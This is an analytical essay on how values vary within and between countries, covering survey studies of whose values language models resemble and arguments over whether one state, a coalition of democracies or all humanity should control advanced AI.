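Developers may differ from the public most on questions about AI itself. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared AI researchers' and the public's opinions about building AI systems that have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. The middle columns of the table give average agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, as if the two groups were equally large.

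| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public | Share of variance between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | −0.70 | 0.20 | 11% |
| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | −0.38 | 0.37 | 8% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 0.06 | −0.35 | 3% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 | 1.43 | 8% |

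On average, the researchers rejected the view that developers should never build such systems, while the public leaned slightly towards it. The share estimated earlier for a typical pair of countries was about 6%, so on three of these four statements, researchers and the public differ more than the people of two typical countries do on a typical question. If AI researchers made this decision, their being AI researchers could matter more than which country they came from.

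Some of the gap may come from knowledge rather than values, because people who work on AI may have a different idea of what such systems would be like. AI researchers are also a much broader group than the employees of the leading companies, let alone the executives. The survey asked about a subject on which researchers have an obvious interest in not being stopped, so it doesn't show that they differ as much from the public about religion, family or obedience.

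### Which populations language models resemble

The people who control an AI system can't decide in advance how it should answer every question. Much of what it does depends on the text it learned from and its later training, so its values could differ from both its makers' values and their country's. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the same questionnaires they give people.

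*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns to ten models made in China and ten made in the United States. All twenty answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. Writing the questions in Chinese, or telling the models to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the skew only slightly. Training data may be the reason. A LessWrong commenter had suggested in April 2025 that Chinese developers would have to train on Western text to get enough data, and that this would make it harder to align their systems with the CCP's values.

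So far, a model's survey answers are a poor guide to its maker's nationality. The models' answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, but that doesn't show which Americans, or which Westerners, the models resemble.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied that question in Europe. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. They scored each respondent's closeness to each model, with 1 meaning identical answers and lower scores meaning answers further apart on the scale.

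Richer, more educated and less religious people tended to score higher. People who felt most comfortable about their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Muslims scored 0.035 below the overall average, the lowest of any demographic group. The gap between Sweden, the country closest to the models, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was 0.090, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by education, religion or the other personal characteristics. Bulgarians' education and incomes don't seem to explain the gap, because the differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar mix of people.

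Part of this pattern comes from questions about gender equality and homosexuality. Most models either refuse to answer such questions or answer in favour of equal rights, which puts them further from conservatives. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions.

Their results depend on what counts as a value, as the country shares did. Across all the questions, a respondent's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in closeness, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics explained together. On the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less for most models. A European's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether a model shares their priorities, but a better guide to whether it shares their opinions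 on public issues.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted respondents to the World Values Survey into five types by their scores on Schwartz's values and found that current models were closest to the smallest type, which contains 10.5% of people. This type combines a strong emphasis on self-direction with extreme scores for power. That is hard to reconcile with the models' resemblance to Swedes, whom few people would describe as power-seeking. But the two studies used different questions and measures of closeness, and the models may still differ considerably from the closest of the five types. Neither result shows how a model will behave when it has a decision to make, because choosing a number on a questionnaire is a different task.

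The wording of the prompt also changes whom a model resembles. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages. They measured how far each model's answers were from those of people in 13 countries, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

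| Prompt | Distance of GPT-5.4's plain English answers from people's answers | Distance with this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| The user comes from the country | 0.343 | 0.336 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.343 | 0.270 |

Asking GPT-5.4 questions in another language didn't bring its answers closer to those of the people who speak it, but asking it to predict those people's answers did, especially on religion and gender roles. It still had difficulty with questions about democracy and trust in institutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 also did best when predicting, while prompts that named a country made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least some models can therefore describe other populations' values better than their default answers suggest, so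 if the people in control of an AI system wanted it to take those values into account, they could get part of the way by asking it to.

But even a model that predicted every country's average perfectly could miss the variation within countries. In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models from DeepSeek and other developers simulate Americans and Chinese people of various backgrounds. All the models tended to give the same answer for everyone in a demographic group, although real members disagree. These models were older than those in the other tests, and newer ones may do better. If simulated citizens showed only a quarter of the real variance within countries, a country share of 15% would appear to be 41%. A government that consulted simulated publics instead of real ones would then think countries were far more uniform,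 and far more different from each other, than they are.

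## What the figures imply for control by one state, an alliance or all states

People who cite the within-country finding usually assume that diversity among power holders is worth having. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could shape the long-term future, gives reasons why it might be and estimates how much is enough. It suggests a best number of between 10,000 and a million power holders, assuming they differ as much as people picked at random from all humanity. This range comes from simple models with guessed inputs. It leaves out fairness and legitimacy, which is one reason Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher.

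### Trade, shared goods and reflection

People with different values can trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a possible future in which most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life and a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the small group took every other galaxy within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

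*The value of moral diversity* turns this idea into a model with three types of power holder. Easygoers care only about what happens near home. Bodhisattvas, a name borrowed from Buddhism, have the correct values and want to fill distant space with flourishing beings of many kinds. Rivals want the same distant resources for an incompatible purpose, such as leaving space untouched. At an auction, easygoers bid only for the Milky Way and its surroundings, so bodhisattvas and rivals split the rest according to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals:

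fraction of possible value achieved = B / (B + R)

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. For power holders picked at random, the formula gives these averages:

| Power holders | Average fraction of possible value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

A group of 100 will usually contain no bodhisattvas. Once a group is large enough to be sure to include some, adding more people no longer helps, because it adds rivals at the same rate. Forethought estimates that between one in a million and one in four people are bodhisattvas, so the group size at which the gains stop is very uncertain.

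Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose people value a dollar spent on their own projects a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on some shared good. Nobody acting alone would pay for the shared good. But if more than a thousand people agree to pay a dollar each, they all gain, because each person gives up one dollar and gets over a thousand dollars of shared spending.

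People who share power may also reason better than someone who rules alone. Flatterers, including AI ones, could surround a lone ruler, whereas a few dozen equals who disagree can challenge each other. A larger group is more likely to include rare moral outlooks, which may contain insights that others would accept if someone had the resources to develop them. Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first 10,000 power holders.

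But diversity also carries risks. If one person in a million would destroy something of enormous value given the chance, a random group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including such a person, and a random group of a million has a 63% chance. This matters only if one power holder could do that much damage alone, which Forethought considers fairly unlikely. People with different values may also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Forethought warns that using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value.

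### Small groups and luck

*Convergence and Compromise* also argues that when few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has a correct moral view. A reader replied that this was probably true but incomplete. A small random group is more likely to contain nobody with good values, but also more likely to contain an unusually large share of people who have them. On average, the share is the same as in the whole population, and only the variance is higher. A co-author of the essay agreed.

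Higher variance in the share of power held by people with good values makes the future worse on average if each increase in that share adds less value than the one before. For example, if the future's value is the square root of that share, the first 1% of power raises the value from 0 to 0.1, while the last 1% adds only 0.005. The table assumes that 10% of humanity has good values and that power is split equally among people chosen at random.

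| Power holders | Chance that none has good values | Average value if it equals the fraction | If it equals the square root | If it equals the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
| All humanity | 0% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.010 |

If the value of the outcome rises with the square root of the share of power that good values hold, sharing power among everyone has three times the expected value of giving it all to one randomly chosen ruler. The single ruler has the higher expected value if the outcome instead rises with the square of that share, meaning that good values achieve little until they hold nearly all the power.

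Trade makes the square-root function more plausible, because people with a small share of power can first trade for whatever others value least. Majority voting makes it less plausible. If 10% of people have good values, one ruler chosen at random has a 10% chance of having them, but a randomly chosen committee of eleven has only a 0.03% chance of having a good majority. The case for spreading power therefore depends on what minorities can do with their share. The reader who made the point about variance added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which is a reason to distrust small groups whatever the function.

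The square root can also be used to compare countries. Suppose countries are equally large, and 18% of people have good values in half of them and 2% in the other half. The country share is then 7%. If the whole population of one random country shares power, the average value is 0.28, compared with 0.32 if all humanity shares it. But if the country share is 31%, as it is for sexuality, and good values exist only in countries with about a quarter of the world's people, the average is 0.16. In these examples, choosing one country loses between a tenth and a half of the value, and choosing one person loses two thirds.

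### Which measure matters for which reason

| Reason to want diversity | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Trade between people who want different things | Presence, as long as those people have something to trade |
| Bargaining between people who want the same resources | Weight |
| A compromise that averages everyone's views | The difference between the group's average and the world's |
| Insights from rare outlooks | Presence among the power holders themselves |

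None of these reasons depends directly on spread, the measure behind the within-country finding.

Even with trade, a group may need more than a presence in the country that controls AI, because presence is enough only if nobody else competes for what the group wants. In the earlier example of a country of 340 million whose average is above the world's, only 190 people shared the view of humanity's lowest one in 10,000. Suppose those 190 are the country's only bodhisattvas, while their 34,000 rivals are as common there as elsewhere. The bodhisattvas would then get 0.6% of the distant resources if the country's citizens shared power, compared with 50% if all humanity did.

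### The case for one state

If all the citizens of a state of 340 million people really shared power, there would be hundreds of times as many power holders as Forethought's models require. Almost any view that one person in 10,000 holds worldwide would have supporters there. A single state could also act without waiting for allies, and would not have to give rivals access to dangerous systems. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

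Another argument for American over Chinese control is about institutions rather than what the two populations think. The forum essay mentioned earlier, on a future under the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the best futures may require moral ideas nobody has yet had, and that a society where people can argue freely is more likely to find them. The essay cites Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but has become liberal and pluralistic, as a sign that the problem lies more in the Party's system of government than in Chinese values.

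Taiwan is only one case, but it shows that populations with a similar heritage can live under very different governments. The argument also makes the survey figures less relevant, because institutions determine which of a population's many views have any effect. But the argument supports American control only while American institutions stay open. The recent fall in the US liberal democracy score shows that they can weaken quickly, and a reader of the essay doubted that the Western model of government would survive AGI.

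The figures on which views are present in a country therefore support control by one state only if its citizens share that control. Even then, views that are rare in that country but common elsewhere would have little weight.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what should happen if the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. They tentatively prefer a coalition of democracies to either a single state or a body that includes every country.

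Their main worry about a single state is that its leader might turn the project into an autocracy. They suppose that a democracy's leader has a 20% chance of trying. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four countries' risks are independent. If there were a 5% chance that some common cause, such as a war, turned all four governments authoritarian at once, the total risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times as high. The calculation also assumes that no member could run the project alone, which might be false if one country had all the data centres.

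Within these limits, the argument is a good reason to prefer several governments to one. It doesn't depend on how much the members' populations differ, because even countries with identical values could check each other.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that a coalition captures most of the available moral diversity, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people by a hundred million, while including the rest of humanity multiplies it only by another ten or so. That comparison would be fair if each additional person were like a random draw from humanity, but a coalition's citizens are not. The countries they consider most likely to take part are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which together have about 9% of the world's people. The earlier calculation has figures on homosexuality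 for five of these eight countries. In those five, 19% of people reject it, compared with 23% in the United States alone and 63% worldwide. Including the other three would raise the coalition's figure to about the American one at most. On that question, adding the seven allies makes control no more representative of the world than American control alone, and probably slightly less.

The most controversial argument for limiting the coalition's membership is that including every country could increase the risk of authoritarianism. The evidence cited is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the eight likely members. This argument would justify excluding people because of what they think. Someone might reasonably accept that to protect democracy, but they can't also claim that the coalition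 preserves the range of human values.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition to build AI "according to their common values". Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries with less similar values could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the coalition would eventually include the whole world.

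Amodei argues for a coalition on the grounds of security and preventing tyranny, and the survey figures don't weaken either argument. But the coalition would begin with states chosen for their similar values, so its members' values would differ little at first. The differences would grow only as less similar countries joined, under rules they had not written. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead partly because they could then shape those rules and norms.

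MacAskill and Hadshar would also give members fixed votes weighted by population or something similar. With one vote per country, each person in about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. With one vote per person, a country could seize control by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. Fixed weights would prevent that, but they would become unfair if populations later changed for ordinary reasons.

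### The case for including everyone

If all humanity shares control, every view is by definition included at its worldwide weight, so nobody has to estimate which views a smaller group would lose. The people who bear the risks would also have a say in managing them. Ryan's reply to Amodei, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and people are more likely to follow rules that they helped to write. Ryan also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's proposal only as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to share.

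Ryan draws his model from the nuclear age, when rivals as well as allies joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. He proposes a body with authority beyond any single coalition that could certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them where necessary. He concedes that inspection is hard to design, since in 2001 the United States withdrew from negotiations on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

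Excluded countries raise the same objection. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed in September that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI development. The plan wouldn't leave China out of every agreement, because democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) points out that even if the United States and China did agree, their decisions could determine how AI is governed in countries that had no part in the talks.

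Including every state also wouldn't mean including every person, because only about a quarter of humanity lives in democracies, and most people would be represented by a government they can't freely replace. An assembly of all governments would probably contain a wider range of values than a coalition of democracies, but some of its members would represent a ruling party instead of a population.

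A worldwide vote could also harm minorities. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things that matter enormously to a minority and very little to anyone else. A worldwide majority rejects homosexuality, so giving that view its full weight in a single rule for everyone would be disastrous for gay people in countries that now accept them. Including all humanity therefore protects diversity best if people divide resources or keep some areas of life outside majority control. Forethought notes that a small fraction of all resources would be enough to give people with some moral views a nearly ideal future.

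The fear that a few people would use advanced AI for mass destruction is a weak reason to prefer control by one country to control by all countries. Even if only one person in 100 million would do this, a country of 340 million has a 97% chance of containing at least one who would. A system that gives any individual enough power to do it is unsafe under either arrangement.

The practical objection is harder to answer. Sharing control among all states would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and MacAskill and Hadshar fear that insisting on this could lead it to go ahead alone. Someone could therefore believe that all humanity should share control and still support a coalition as the best arrangement likely to happen. That choice depends on what governments would agree to, which the survey figures don't measure.

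### "My country first"

Like the Greek and the Turk who each hold their own homeland sacred, people who put their own country first can give the same answer and want opposed things. The figures for states and alliances don't reflect this. Suppose two countries, A and B, have equal populations. In each, 60% of people say their own country's interests should come first, and 40% say everyone's interests should count equally. The result depends on how an analyst scores the answers:

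| Question | Yes in A | Yes in B | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should your own country come first? | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Should A come first? | 60% | 0% | 43% |
| Should B come first? | 0% | 60% | 43% |

Surveys normally ask the question in the top row. By that measure, A has 100% of the world's spread, and nationalism has the same weight in A as in the world. Yet nobody in A wants B to come first, as B's nationalists do. If A alone controlled advanced AI, its nationalists would be the people least likely to represent B's nationalists, even though both groups gave the same answer.

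If the same proportion of people in every country put their own country first, a group's share of these loyalties equals its share of the world's population. That is about 4% for the United States and 9% for the eight likely coalition members. The earlier alliance that included India and the other large democracies would have only 39%. More disagreement among a group's citizens would not raise any of these figures.

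The same difficulty affects other survey questions. Presumably few of the Russians and Americans who approved of rule by a strong leader were thinking of a leader from the other country. Someone who wants a strong leader in New Delhi wouldn't necessarily accept one in Washington, so the 64% that MacAskill and Hadshar cite doesn't measure how many people would support autocratic control of AI by a foreigner.

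People with the same priority can be harder to reconcile than people with different ones. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no single act can worship both gods. Similarly, a questionnaire would record two countries as agreeing if both put their own security first, but each may see the other's defences as preparation for an attack and arm itself further. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores this problem, known as the security dilemma, and that hostility towards China could create the danger he wants to avoid.

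The mix of nationalities can also change which goals a group pursues together. In an example from *The value of moral diversity*, ten people from ten different countries each value spending on copies of themselves at 1, on their own nation's glory at 0.8 and on a universal good at 0.11. If all ten put their resources into the universal good, each gets 10 × 0.11, or 1.1, which is more than the 1 they could each get alone, so they would agree to do it. If they had the same attitudes but all came from one country, they would agree to fund its glory instead, because that would give each of them 10 × 0.8, or 8.

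How much this matters depends on what people mean by putting their country first. If they mainly want it to be safe and prosperous, advanced AI could make every country rich while taking little from the others. Amodei's coalition and MacAskill and Hadshar's are both meant to share benefits with outsiders, and MacAskill and Hadshar add that outsiders should get credible guarantees of their sovereignty. But people who want their country to be the most powerful, or to own a disputed territory, can't all get what they want. Even outsiders' prosperity would depend on the generosity of whoever controls the AI, since outsiders without power would have little to offer in exchange.

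### Consent and fair representation

Suppose countries A and B had the same mix of opinions and nobody in either was a nationalist. If A ruled both, no view would lose weight and every decision might come out the same. But the people of B would still have no say in how they were governed and no way to remove a government that started to mistreat them.

People's right to take part in a decision has little to do with how much variance in values they add. Very little of the variance within a typical country lies between men and women, so an all-male electorate would contain nearly all of the country's variety of opinion. Hardly anyone today would accept that as a reason to deny women the vote, because the case for women's suffrage never depended on women having unusual opinions. People outside a state or alliance that controls advanced AI can make the same argument, whether 5% or 50% of the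 variance in values lies between countries.

This doesn't prove that everyone must have an equal vote on every decision about AI. States already make many decisions that affect foreigners, and most people accept some of them. The Korea Times' *AI supremacy* (2026), an opinion piece, argues only that no company or state should have unilateral control over the AI systems that shape humanity, and calls for international checks on them. Consent could come through such checks or through a treaty that each country is free to leave. Either would require asking people outside the controlling group, even if their survey answers closely matched those of its members.

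### Values after reflection

Survey answers record what people think now, but the people who control advanced AI could spend centuries deciding, with help from AI advisers, what to do with distant resources. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. People who now agree about health and wealth may agree only because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for.

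Reflection could move the country share in either direction. Suppose the variance in people's values is now 100, the country share is 15%, and reflection adds another 900 of variance. If each person's views change independently, the country share falls to 1.5%, and a country's citizens end up nearly as varied as humanity as a whole. But if half of the added variance comes from changes that compatriots share, perhaps because they all use the same national AI adviser, the country share rises to about 47%.

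Reflection might also bring everyone to the same conclusions. Then even a single ruler who reflected carefully and acted on the result could produce an excellent future. Forethought thinks this convergence is unlikely, because people may start from different assumptions, reflect in different ways or reject arguments whose conclusions they dislike. If people don't converge, today's surveys can't show which country contains the people whose values after reflection would be best.

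That uncertainty is a reason to avoid permanent arrangements. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a coalition should govern for a fixed number of years under a binding agreement to renegotiate, like the one made by the countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat. This would leave time for values to change before anyone made irreversible decisions. But by then the coalition might be powerful enough to ignore the agreement. And unless the renegotiation included the countries left out at the start, their people's values would have no more influence than before.
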